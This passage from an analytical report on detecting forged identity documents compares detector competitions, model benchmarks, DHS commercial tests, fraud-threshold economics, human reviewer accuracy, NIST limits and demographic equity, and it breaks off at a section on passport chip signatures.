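Researchers can guard against some of this. If a generator adds screen texture to the attack images, they can put the genuine images through a similar process without the screen, so that the generator's traces appear in both groups. They can reserve one generator for testing. They can also hide the altered field and train again. If accuracy stays high, the detector must be using something else. In a test of this kind on IDNet, accuracy fell to 50% when the personal fields were blacked out, so the detectors had been using the forged fields. However, what they learned from those fields applied to only one template.

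Even with these precautions, detectors still need to be tested on real documents. Das and colleagues report that in the ID-card competitions, detectors trained on companies' private images did much better than those trained on public datasets.

### What a release gives forgers and defenders

IDSPACE favors settings that make a generated card resemble the original. The same settings would be useful to someone selling forged licenses.

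How much a release helps forgers depends on what it contains. Software that adds moiré or printer dots is nearly useless to them, because they want fewer copying traces. A collection of finished cards helps them little because the names and faces are wrong, though it does show which kinds of forgery were used to train detectors. A sharp blank template of a current document is more useful. A generator with the fonts and positions already worked out is the most useful of these, because it can fill in thousands of cards consistently.

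Forgers can already buy templates cheaply, and the forged document may be only a small part of the cost of a fraud attempt. A free research template for a license that sellers already offer probably changes little. One for a newly issued design that nobody has copied yet could matter much more.

The makers of these datasets took some precautions. Guan and colleagues marked the templates they illustrated "for research purposes". Xie and colleagues used only computer-generated portraits and left out working barcodes, so a bank that compares the barcode with the printed text should catch one of their cards. This safeguard works only for types of document that have a barcode, and only when the checker reads it. Xie and colleagues also say they deliberately limited the realism of the images, which is hard to reconcile with a method that searches for the greatest similarity. They published both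 the code and the images.

IDNet has been downloaded more than 11,000 times. That count combines downloads of the dataset's eight parts, so if everyone downloaded all eight, there were about 1,400 downloaders, which is still a lot for a specialized dataset. The count doesn't show whether they were university laboratories or forgers.

Withholding everything also does harm. Boned and colleagues note that earlier researchers never released their generated cards, so nobody could use them to compare detectors. Das and colleagues warn that results on private data hide how detectors fail. This mainly hurts universities, new companies, and agencies choosing between vendors, because they have no customers of their own to supply real images. Xie and colleagues built IDSPACE partly because the General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security lacked data for evaluating vendors'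 software. An established vendor with millions of real images loses much less, and may even benefit if its competitors have nothing to train on.

Safeguards reduce the risk but have different drawbacks. The cards of invented design that Korshunov and colleagues made for FantasyID are useless to a forger because no bank accepts them, but the detectors that did best on them weren't the best on real documents. Using only patches of real cards, as in FakeIDet, protects the cardholders but removes the overall layout, so a detector can't learn whether the fields are in the right places or consistent with each other.

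Controlled access lets approved researchers use whole, real documents. Das and colleagues recommend secure facilities with standard audit logs and clear limits on redistribution. DeepID used a simpler version, a private test set, which works well for testing but doesn't let anyone train on the images. For training, several banks could each train a copy of the same detector on their own documents and share only the changes to its weights. Those changes can still reveal something about the training images, so this arrangement needs its own privacy protection.

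Das and colleagues also advise against publishing sensitive prompts, working recipes and high-resolution reusable templates without safeguards. Researchers can still release in full their test results, methods for simulating copies, and forged cards from invented countries without helping forgers much. The case for controlled access is strongest for generators tuned to documents now in circulation, which are also the ones banks and government testers would find most useful.

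## How detectors perform on unfamiliar documents and attacks

A detector in use has to handle cards from countries absent from its training data, photographed with unfamiliar phones and forged by methods its developers may never have seen. Most published results don't cover this, because researchers train and test on parts of a single collection. In a harder test, an outsider keeps the images hidden and runs the developer's finished detector on them. Korshunov and colleagues did this for edited files in the DeepID challenge. Two German research institutions, Hochschule Darmstadt and Fraunhofer IGD, have run a yearly competition with Facephi since 2024 for copied and altered cards.

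### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

The first two editions used the same hidden images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico. The 2025 count was 5,000 genuine images and 18,851 attacks. The attacks were paper and plastic prints, screen copies, and cards with a face or text swapped in from another card. The organizers didn't test injection attacks.

They rank entries by a weighted average of three rejection rates:

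AV_Rank = 0.2 × BPCER10 + 0.3 × BPCER20 + 0.5 × BPCER100.

A lower AV_Rank is better, and half the weight goes to the strictest threshold, where only 1% of attacks get through. A detector that guessed at random would reject 90%, 95% and 99% of genuine cards at the three thresholds, giving it an AV_Rank of 96%.

In 2024 the organizers supplied no training data. Ten teams registered, but only five submitted valid entries. The best entry, from an anonymous team, had an EER of 21.87% and an AV_Rank of about 74%. A year later Incode won the open track with an EER of 6.36% and an AV_Rank of 14.76%.

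The fall from 21.87% to 6.36% looks like a year of rapid progress, but much of it was probably there already. Tapia and colleagues write that their own baseline detectors had significantly outperformed every entry in 2024. They used the same three setups again in 2025, and the best of them had an EER of 6.07%, slightly lower than the winner's. Incode finished ahead only on AV_Rank, by 14.76% to 14.80%, which is a tie for practical purposes. So the improvement mostly measures how far one outside team caught up with the organizers. (Incode has since written that it beat the baseline in 2024 as well, which contradicts the organizers' paper.)

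The test images were also a little less hidden in 2025, because the organizers' website returned the error rates after each submission to the open track. A team could therefore try several versions and keep the one that happened to work best on these cards. The effect is probably small, since the seven teams made 49 submissions, an average of seven each.

### What the training data explains

Most teams in the open track described what they had trained on, so it is possible to compare their data with their results.

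| Detector | Genuine images in training | Attack images in training | EER | BPCER100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline 1 | 64,933, private | 202,731, private | 6.07% | 23.64% |
| Incode | About 130,000, mostly private | About 88,000, partly generated | 6.36% | 23.04% |
| Baseline 2 | The same 64,933 | 55,514, public | 7.10% | 22.68% |
| Baseline 3 | The same 64,933 | 258,245, private and public | 8.86% | 27.64% |
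| Idiap | About 48,000, mainly Swiss and neighboring countries | About 6,000, plus the competition's artificial set | 31.94% | 87.72% |
| InvestigAI | 32,419, public | 103,613, public | 34.64% | 94.26% |

The three baselines are the most informative rows because the organizers kept the genuine images the same and changed only the attacks. Replacing 202,731 private attack images with 55,514 public ones, made from mock cards, raised the EER by about one percentage point and slightly lowered the BPCER100. Adding the public attacks to the private ones made the detector worse. A developer with good genuine images can apparently use attacks from a public dataset with little loss in performance.

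The reverse doesn't seem to hold. InvestigAI also took its "genuine" images from public datasets, where the cards are invented, and its EER was 34.64% even though it trained on more images than Baseline 2. The two used different neural networks, so the data may not explain the whole difference in EER.

Tapia and colleagues conclude that the genuine images make a significant difference. I think the table supports a narrower claim, that developers may need genuine images similar to those the detector will check, and that real cards from elsewhere may not be much of a substitute. Idiap had 48,000 images of real documents and still did badly. Those came mainly from Switzerland and its neighbors, whereas the baselines' genuine cards came from Spain, Chile, Argentina and Costa Rica, so Chile is in both the baselines' training data and the test. According to the *First Competition on Presentation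 Attack Detection on ID Card*, the organizers also built both the private training set and the test set, and made the attacks in both the same way. If the genuine photographs in the two sets were also captured with similar phones and apps, the baselines had a further advantage.

Panama's cards were the hardest for both tracks, and screen copies were the hardest attack in the open one.

### Training only on invented cards

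The other track in 2025 gave every team the same 12,000 artificial images and allowed no other data. The images cover 155 templates from 24 countries. The 3,000 that represent genuine cards are photographs of invented cards printed on plastic.

The winning team, Dragons, had an EER of 11.34% in the results table (11.44% in the paper's abstract). The runner-up, Idiap, had 14.12%, and the organizers' baseline for this track had 16.51%. Dragons and Idiap both adapted CLIP, the general image network. These results are respectable for detectors that had never been shown an officially issued card in this training, but Dragons still had a BPCER100 of 61.04%.

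The artificial and open tracks count errors differently, so the gap between Dragons' 11.34% and Incode's 6.36% can't be attributed to artificial data alone. The test has 8,000 genuine images and 5,969 prints in the artificial track, but 5,000 and 8,969 in the open track. The difference is evidently 3,000 plastic prints, which counted as genuine cards for Dragons and as attacks for Incode.

This could make Dragons' result look better than it is. At its equal-error threshold, Dragons rejected about 907 of the 8,000 images labeled genuine. The rejection rate for the 5,000 officially issued cards could be as high as 18%, if all 907 rejections were among those cards and Dragons accepted every plastic print, which resemble its training images.

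(The plastic prints probably also explain a discrepancy about the size of the test. The 2024 paper counts 21,000 images and the 2025 paper 23,851, although Tapia and colleagues call the set unchanged. Adding 3,000 prints to the first count and removing 149 other images gives exactly the second. The best 2024 entry has an AV_Rank of 74.80% in one paper and 74.30% in the other, so the comparison between the years hardly changes.)

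Some of the large pretrained networks also took one or two minutes per image, which is too long for a customer waiting to open an account.

### The 2026 competition

The third competition on detecting forged ID cards and passports was the first edition to include passports, and more than 63 teams registered. Incode won both tracks, with an AV_Rank of 27.82% in the artificial track and 68.71% in the open one (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026, *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports*).

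AV_Rank is a weighted average of three numbers, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is always BPCER100. The winner's AV_Rank of 68.71% therefore means that it rejected at least 68.71% of the genuine documents when 1% of attacks got through. The same company had rejected 23.04% the year before.

Incode's detector is unlikely to have become three times worse in a year, so the test must have become harder. The competition's rules, IJCB PAD ID-Card 2026, describe one hidden test set for both tracks, with cards from at least four countries, but don't specify how it relates to the earlier images. The 2026 competition also added passports, so its scores can't be treated as a continuation of the series from 21.87% to 6.36%. They do suggest that the 6.36% was specific to a fairly narrow test.

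In the published rankings, the winner's AV_Rank fell from 40.48% to 27.82% in the artificial track, where teams had a new training set, but rose from 14.76% in the open track. Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* says that error rates have fallen in both tracks year after year, which the rankings support only for the artificial track. Its claim that no system yet handles identity documents from any country with a low error rate is better supported.

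Facephi also takes the gap between 27.82% and 68.71% as a sign of how much harder detection becomes outside the laboratory, which is probably part of the explanation. But the two tracks also set different tasks, because the 2026 rules again treat plastic prints as attacks in the open track and as genuine in the other. A detector in the open track therefore has to reject plastic reproductions of cards, and good ones have no screen pattern or paper texture.

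Every team on the artificial track had the same data, but their results varied widely. Incode reports an EER of 8.42% for its own entry, 10.68% for the next team and about 24% for the median, with several teams above 40%. This spread shows that design matters when the data is fixed. It can't support Incode's conclusion that data access isn't the deciding factor, because the experiment didn't vary the data. The 2025 baselines are better evidence about what happens when the data changes.

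### FREUID and less common documents

Identity documents from four Latin American countries are a small sample of those used worldwide. The FREUID challenge, which the identity-verification company Microblink organized on the competition platform Kaggle in 2026, drew 266 teams and used seven Asian and African document types, with text in Latin and Arabic scripts. According to Microblink's *FREUID Challenge*, the forgeries combine digital and physical manipulation, and some of the documents are printed on plastic and photographed again.

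The combination is useful because FantasyID contains only digital edits and the yearly competition excludes injected files, so a team could do well in either without being tested on a card that was digitally edited and then printed. The choice of documents matters too, since a bank in Lagos or Karachi can't learn much from an error rate on Chilean cards.

FREUID's "genuine" documents are generated images and plastic cards, not government-issued cards. A detector's rejection rate could be quite different for the worn cards in customers' wallets, as the DeepID results on real documents showed.

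### Nine public models and 140 forged cards

Das and colleagues tested detectors on forgeries made by editing the text and portraits of European and Indian cards with current image generators. They printed 140 forged cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices, producing 560 attack images. They also took 136 images of genuine documents under matching conditions. Some of the genuine cards share a template with the forgeries, so a model couldn't do well just by recognizing the type of card.

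Four of the nine models were general vision-language models, which the researchers queried on June 1, 2026 for a verdict and a confidence score. The other five were image detectors. Sunlight used the weights from the DeepID challenge, and the other four were trained on public datasets. None had been trained on the test cards or their templates. The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.5.

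| Model | Attacks accepted | Genuine images rejected | EER | BPCER100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 78.24% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.14% | 0.00% | 14.71% | 93.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 73.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% |
| DINOv2 | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 97.06% |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 27.86% | 32.35% | 32.32% | 79.41% |
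| EdgeDoc | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.79% |
| Sunlight | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% |
| Two-Branch | 32.14% | 82.35% | 52.14% | 100.00% |

GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate, 13.77%. But when the threshold let through only 1% of the attacks, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine images. Das and colleagues conclude that none of the models is reliable enough to use alone.

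EdgeDoc and Sunlight did about as well as guessing, which isn't surprising because they were designed to find edits in files. Printing and rephotographing a card hides most of the traces they rely on. Since they weren't designed for this kind of attack, the result is little evidence of how well either would detect an injected file.

The vision-language models had a different weakness. Their score is the confidence level they output, and a model may output the same few values repeatedly. If it gives most genuine cards and a handful of forgeries the same 95% score for being genuine, any threshold that rejects those forgeries also rejects those genuine cards. This may explain how Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 2.94% of genuine images at the default threshold but all of them at the strict one.

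The effective sample is smaller than 696 images because, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, several photographs of one card aren't independent. Every attack rate in the first column is a whole number of 140ths, and every rejection rate in the second is a whole number of 34ths. This would be very unlikely if the models had classified each photograph independently. The four photographs of a card probably received the same result nearly every time, and the genuine images probably show only about 34 documents.

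This affects the strictest figures most. One percent of 140 cards is between one and two cards, so each model's BPCER100 depends almost entirely on the one or two forgeries it scored as most likely to be genuine. The "over 70%" finding suggests that every model scored at least one forgery badly wrong, but the exact percentages mean little. GPT-5 Mini's perfect record on genuine images is also weaker evidence than it looks. Das and colleagues put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate at 2.68%, which assumes that all 136 images are independent. If only the 34 documents are counted as independent, the upper end would be about 10%.

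A few entries look like mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini have the same attack rate, and their average scores for attacks match to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Das and colleagues state that the default threshold is also the equal-error threshold, but the two error rates at that threshold differ (24.29% and 17.65%). I wouldn't rely on the order of the top three.

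OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, and those may do better.

### Untuned and tuned models

Zeng and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Das and colleagues, got much worse results from multimodal models that hadn't been trained for the task. All had EERs above 45%, close to guessing. GPT-5's 13.77% is evidence against a general rule that such models fail. The models may have differed in ability, since Zeng and colleagues were working with SmolVLM2, a compact model that a company could run itself. The cards and attacks also differed. Even a detector with GPT-5's error rates isn't usable alone.

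Training changed SmolVLM2's results. After Zeng and colleagues adapted it using genuine Chilean and Mexican cards, its EER was 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones. However, every model they tested gave unstable results on artificial passports from Poland, Portugal and Spain. It isn't clear whether the passports were hard because they were unfamiliar or because they were artificial.

A few local cards can also be enough to adapt a detector to a new country. Rocamora and colleagues' follow-up used 50 people's real cards from each new country. Das and colleagues report that it had an average EER of 3.10% and a BPCER20 of 2.80%, close to what full training achieves. The attacks were all screen copies and color prints, so the result doesn't show that 50 cards prepare a detector for an unfamiliar kind of forgery.

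### Commercial checks on American IDs

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial products on US state IDs, which the vendors presumably know well. In the first test, 12 document-checking systems examined 1,000 genuine IDs and 1,000 fakes using several kinds of smartphone. DHS never released the detailed results, but found that accuracy varied with the issuing state and the phone. It recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* traces NIST's 10% limit to that recommendation.

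The second test, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, evaluated seven products identified by code numbers. DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each kind of error. The fakes came through Homeland Security Investigations, a law enforcement agency, so they may be closer to what criminals use than a researcher's printouts are.

Five of the seven products accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine IDs, Biometric Update reported. Only one product met the minimum on every measure. One of the others accepted less than 3% of genuine IDs but more than 10% of the fakes.

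Two vendors identified themselves afterward, and they were the two with the best results to advertise. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their error rates:

| Product | Fakes accepted | Genuine IDs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |

Incode's 13.79% error rate in the DHS test can be consistent with its win in the ID-card competition the same year. In the competition, its detector rejected 2.56% of genuine cards at a threshold that let through 10% of attacks, and a looser threshold would have rejected fewer genuine cards. Incode seems to have chosen a looser threshold for the DHS test. Because the test gives only one pair of error rates for Incode, it doesn't show how many attacks the detector would have let through at Microblink's rejection rate.

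Microblink's result is easily the best public one for a commercial product, and it shows that both error rates can be low, at least for familiar documents. How widely it applies depends on which IDs DHS used. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. The difference matters because the first test found that accuracy varied by state.

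The 2025 test also provides little evidence about image generators. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that DHS is extending the tests to cover AI-generated documents. Those results should be more informative about the products banks buy than the nine-model test, particularly if DHS names the vendors or publishes error rates for each type of attack.

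## Error thresholds, false alarms and forgers who adapt

A bank that knows a detector's error rates still has to choose a threshold, and the best choice depends on what share of its applicants are forgers. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1% of them, or 1,000, send forged documents. A bank rarely knows its true fraud rate, because it can't count the forgeries it missed. Suppose also that the bank's detector has the error rates that Tapia and colleagues measured for Incode, which won the open track of the 2025 competition.

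| Share of forgeries accepted | Forgeries stopped | Genuine applicants flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900 | 2,534 | 26% |
| 5% | 950 | 8,989 | 10% |
| 1% | 990 | 22,810 | 4% |

At the strictest threshold, 96% of the alarms are false, because honest applicants outnumber forgers 99 to 1. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

*f*(1 − *A*) / [*f*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *f*)*B*],

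where *f* is the share of applicants who send forgeries, *A* the APCER and *B* the BPCER. If 10% of applicants were forgers, 32% of the alarms would be right at the strictest threshold and 80% at the loosest. If only 0.1% were, the figures would be 0.4% and 3.4%. A cryptocurrency exchange that attracts a lot of fraud and a small savings bank could therefore buy the same detector and sensibly set it differently.

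Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest stops 90 more forgeries and flags 20,276 more genuine applicants, or about 225 for each extra forgery stopped. If a person reviews every flagged application for $5 each, the extra reviews cost about $1,130 per extra forgery stopped. The strictest threshold then makes sense only if an accepted forgery costs the bank more than that.

The trade-off is less severe with documents the detector handles well. With the error rates Biometric Update reports for Microblink's product in the Homeland Security test of US IDs, the bank would stop 991 forgeries and flag about 3,100 genuine applicants. That is about as many forgeries stopped as in the strictest row of the table, with about a seventh of the false alarms.

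### How well people spot false documents

The $1,130 figure assumes that the reviewer is always right. Most of the evidence on reviewers' accuracy is about face matching, which researchers have studied much more than document inspection.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and, according to TIME's *Study*, turned away 6% of the people whose photograph was genuine. Students did about as well in a similar comparison. Some officers were very accurate, but neither their training nor their years in the job explained why.

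Identity Week describes an experiment in which people used face recognition software to look for passport fraud. Students and ordinary passport officers were wrong half the time when deciding whether a face was among the candidates the software returned. Highly trained and experienced facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. Choosing reviewers by test results may help an employer more than giving everyone the same course.

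People also miss a larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. In an experiment reported in Medical Xpress' *Study shows face matching for passports and IDs incredibly fallible* (2014), observers missed about 20% of mismatches when they were frequent and more than 40% when they were rare. The researchers tried several ways to get observers to slow down and catch their errors, with little success. Later experiments found the same effect in professional ID screeners.

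This affects the choice of threshold. At the strictest threshold, about 4% of the documents that reach the reviewers are forged, compared with 26% at the loosest. Suppose the reviewers miss 40% of the forgeries at the strictest threshold and 20% at the loosest. They would then stop 594 forgeries at the strictest and 720 at the loosest, so the strictest threshold would let more fraud through. These miss rates come from a face-matching task and may not apply to documents, but a bank could measure its own reviewers' miss rate by slipping known forgeries into their queue.

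Morphed portraits are even harder to detect. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes a study in which 572 people, including border guards, document examiners and students, judged whether the document picture in a pair was genuine or morphed. Border guards were right 64.7% of the time and face comparison experts 72.6%, while guessing would give 50%. Senior document examiners did about eight points better than first-level ones, and people combined with algorithms could beat either alone. The experiments in *Face morphing attacks* used higher-quality morphs than earlier research. Training didn't improve people's performance on them, and a simple computer model did better than the participants.

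There is much less evidence about the document itself. Vinogradov argues that untrained people should find documents harder to judge than faces, because everyone looks at faces all day but few people know how an issuer prints a card or what its background looks like under magnification. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it. Frontex's *Document Challenge II* tested the question more directly by having 39 border officers and seven inspection machines examine 213 documents in a simulated border check. Frontex's public description doesn't give their error rates. Border officers can also tilt and touch a passport, so their results would probably overstate how well a reviewer would do with a phone picture.

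### The NIST limits for document checks

In NIST's current guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues define the one-in-ten limits for document-checking software as follows:

document false acceptance rate = false documents accepted / false documents processed ≤ 0.1,

document false rejection rate = genuine documents rejected / genuine documents processed ≤ 0.1.

Incode's competition results would meet both limits at the first two thresholds in the table, but the strictest threshold would exceed the second limit because it rejects 23% of genuine cards. An agency that wants to let through only 1% of forgeries therefore needs a better detector or another kind of check.

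The word "processed" makes the second limit easier to meet than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people with genuine licenses try to enroll, and the software can't get a usable picture from 200 of them. If it rejects 80 of the other 800, its false rejection rate is 10%, even though 28% of the applicants were unable to enroll.

The guidelines also require that tests resemble actual use and cover every type of document the service accepts, and that the results be published. They recommend independent testing but don't require it. The service must train human inspectors, assess them, and reassess them every year or whenever a significant new threat appears, but the guidelines set no numerical limit on their errors, so the service decides how many are too many.

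### Who gets wrongly rejected

The US General Services Administration (GSA) studied how often five commercial products wrongly rejected people outside the laboratory, using 3,991 participants. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report the results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. According to GSA, volunteers with no tester present photographed both sides of their ID and took a selfie, then repeated this until they had tried all five products in random order. A wrongful rejection could come from any part of the process, including a bad picture, the document check, the face comparison or the test for a live person.

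The researchers compared rejection rates by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone. Some differences would arise by chance, so they calculated a margin for each product. They redrew the sample of participants at random 1,000 times, noted the largest change in any group's rate each time, and set the margin near the high end of those changes. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate differed from the overall rate by more than the margin.

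| Product (code name) | Genuine participants rejected | Range counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

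"Equitable" is a weak term here, because Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still qualified. NIST's rule for face comparison is much tighter and allows no group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If that rule covered the whole process, Marmot's limit for any group would be about 13%.

Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin tones, so a moderate difference is also harder to rule out in this study than a large one is to find. Dingo's rejection rate for this group was above its range, and the rates for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger were close to the top of theirs. The same people used every product, so these four results aren't independent, but they are a good reason to repeat the test with a larger group.

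The overall rates are also high, though NIST's limits would allow nearly as much. The guidelines permit a product to wrongly reject at most 10% of documents and 1% of faces. If the errors were independent, a product at both limits would reject about 10.9% of honest applicants, compared with the 10.5% that Marmot rejected.

Rates in real use could be higher or lower. Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better picture, as a real applicant would. The researchers also submitted some known fraudulent attempts, to keep vendors from simply tuning their products to accept everyone, but excluded them from the results. The published results therefore don't show how many frauds each product accepted, so Marmot may be the most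 accurate of the five or only the most lenient.

### What a rejected applicant can do

Under NIST's guidelines, a service must give applicants a way to complain and resolve problems, make it easy to find and use, and check whether it works. The service should also offer a "trusted referee", a trained person who can decide a case that doesn't fit the normal process. If the applicant failed an automated fraud check, the referee must receive a summary of what went wrong. Someone who has recently changed their name, for example, could show the referee evidence of the change. The service may also accept an "applicant reference", a person who vouches for the applicant.

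Banks don't have to follow these rules, so a bank's customer may have only the bank's own complaints process, or another bank.

The usual fallback is an in-person visit, which is hardest for some of the people most likely to need it. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examines the problem for blind and low-vision people, who may be unable to line up a card or their face in a camera frame. When the US Social Security Administration adopted online checks with selfies and uploaded documents, many people who couldn't complete them faced a trip to a field office. Blind and low-vision people are among the largest groups receiving the agency's disability benefits.

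Fatima and colleagues point out that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Visiting an office is less convenient, and accepting a name, birth date and Social Security number without a document makes fraud easier. They suggest checking a license against motor vehicle records where possible, which could clear some honest applicants whose photographs are poor.

A route made easier for honest people can also attract forgers. NIST therefore requires the different routes to give comparable assurance overall, and requires anyone who vouches for an applicant to pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's.

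### How retries change the odds

The simplest remedy for a wrongful rejection is to let the applicant try again. If the detector rejects 9.08% of genuine cards and each attempt is independent, only 0.07% of honest applicants would fail three times in a row. The actual share may be higher, because someone with a badly worn card may fail every time.

Forgers get more chances too. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts passes is

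1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 5% and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A detector that stops 19 out of 20 forgeries would then miss at least one forgery from most forgers who try 20 times.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The repeated photographs in Das and colleagues' nine-model test suggest that a detector tends to give the same card a similar score each time. In the extreme case, one forgery in 20 always passes and the rest never do, so resubmitting the same image gains nothing. But forgers who change something after each failure may improve their chances. The table compares four made-up cases, all with a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt.

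| How the attempts are related | At least one pass in 3 attempts | At least one pass in 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each forgery always gets the same result | 5% | 5% |
| One forgery in ten passes half the time, the others never | 9% | 10% |
| Attempts are independent | 14% | 64% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point after each failure | 17% | 96% |

The four cases are fairly close after three attempts but very far apart after 20, so a limit on retries protects the bank most against forgers who learn. It can also reject fewer genuine cards than a stricter threshold. If attempts are independent, a forger has a 14% chance of getting through in three tries at a 5% acceptance rate, and an 18% chance in 20 tries at a 1% rate. Lowering the rate at which Incode's detector accepted forgeries from 5% to 1% raised the share of genuine cards it rejected from 9% to 23%.

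A limit on attempts works only if the bank recognizes the forger when he comes back, but he can return with a new name and phone. NIST recommends identifying devices by their hardware and software characteristics, and watching for unusual numbers of applications in a short time. The man in Spain who allegedly made 38 attempts had 24 devices, which would have made a limit per device much less effective.

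Repeated attempts can work against a forger if the bank can link his applications. Suppose he submits 20 related forgeries and each has a 5% chance of passing. On average, the bank accepts one and rejects 19, which it can compare with its other applications. If this exposes the accepted forgery 80% of the time, the forger keeps an average of 0.2 accounts instead of one.

Hiding the reason for a rejection also slows forgers' learning. NIST requires services to stop failed applicants from working out which of their claimed details match official records. Otherwise, a fraudster whose stolen data is partly wrong could correct it one answer at a time. The same reasoning applies to document checks, but honest applicants can't fix a problem nobody tells them about. A reasonable compromise is to tell all applicants when a picture is blurred or has glare, but keep the results of the authenticity tests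 private.

### Whether forgers must win

A bank can tolerate some fraud and is concerned with how much gets through and what it costs. A forger who fails nineteen times for each success may also lose money once he has paid for phones, stolen data and accomplices. The argument that forgers are bound to win because they need to succeed only once is stronger at a border, where one success can be a disaster.

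The history gives some support to the pessimists. Das and colleagues describe a sequence going back to before 2015, in which researchers developed a new kind of detector after each new kind of attack. They responded to consumer editing software with neural networks that judged the whole card. When forgers edited single fields, researchers looked for moiré and breaks in the noise. After AI edits appeared, they began marking altered regions and checking whether the contents made sense. This sequence covers only published research, so it doesn't show how many forgeries got past the detectors that companies were using.

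Researchers have repeatedly broken image classifier defenses that looked strong by designing an attack for each particular defense. But they could often inspect the classifier or query it thousands of times. A forger facing a bank may get only a few yes-or-no answers, and if he has to show the camera a physical card, printing and photography can spoil changes carefully designed to fool the classifier. Most published tests of document detectors use a fixed collection of forgeries, so they provide little evidence of how quickly a forger would adapt under these conditions.

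PADCore's error rate was much lower after training on every attack type, which suggests that retraining helps once the defender has examples. The damage a new method does therefore depends on how long the bank takes to notice it. Suppose forgers send 100 documents a day using a method that passes half the time. If the bank takes 30 days to find examples and retrain, it accepts 1,500 forgeries, compared with 250 if it takes five days.

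Finding those examples is difficult. The bank has plenty of forgeries that its detector caught, but it most needs the ones it accepted, which it may discover only when an account is used for fraud. Training only on caught forgeries does little to help the detector catch the kinds it misses. To find those, the bank can check a random sample of accepted applications more thoroughly. NIST also recommends independent testing, including "red teaming", in which people hired by the service try to defeat it. The method of Xie and colleagues could then turn a few samples into a larger test set, if the bank already has detectors trained on similar documents. The bank should also test the new detector on old forgeries, since forgers can go back to an old method if retraining has made it work again.

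Retraining can't help if the image holds no evidence. Let *D* be the largest difference that any test can achieve between the share of genuine images it accepts and the share of forged images it accepts. The first share is 1 − BPCER and the second is APCER, so for every detector

APCER + BPCER ≥ 1 − *D*.

If *D* is 0.8, a detector might keep both error rates to 10%, but not to 5%. If forged images became statistically identical to genuine ones, *D* would be zero and no detector could do better than guessing. Forgers could reach that point, at least for phone pictures, which lose much of a card's detail, but tests so far don't show that they have. Detectors that fail on unfamiliar forgeries often do well after training on similar ones, so the images did contain signs of forgery that the detectors hadn't learned to use.

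The limit applies only to the evidence the detector examines. A more realistic picture doesn't put an invented license number in a motor vehicle department's records or make an injected file come from the applicant's camera. If a bank also checks the records and the source of the file, better image generators may not help the forger pass. He can respond by using a real person's details and changing only the portrait. The text will then match the issuer's records, so the bank needs a trustworthy copy of the portrait the issuer put on the card to catch him.

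## Passport chips and digital credentials signed by the issuer

A passport chip can give the bank a trustworthy copy of the portrait the issuer put in the passport. The chip stores the portrait and the main printed details, digitally signed by the issuing country. According to ICAO, more than 140 states and other bodies, such as the United Nations, issue passports with a chip, and over a billion are in circulation.

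### How a digital signature works

The issuer creates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign data, software first calculates the data's hash, a number of fixed length that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data, but creating a matching signature requires the private key.

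In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is

4⁷ mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. A checker cubes the signature and gets

16³ mod 33 = 4,

which matches the hash. If a forger changes the data and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. He needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5. With only 33 candidates he would soon find 14, but a typical RSA key has more than 600 digits, which rules out trying every number. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms, so their statement doesn't show whether passport signatures are affected.

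### Checking a passport chip

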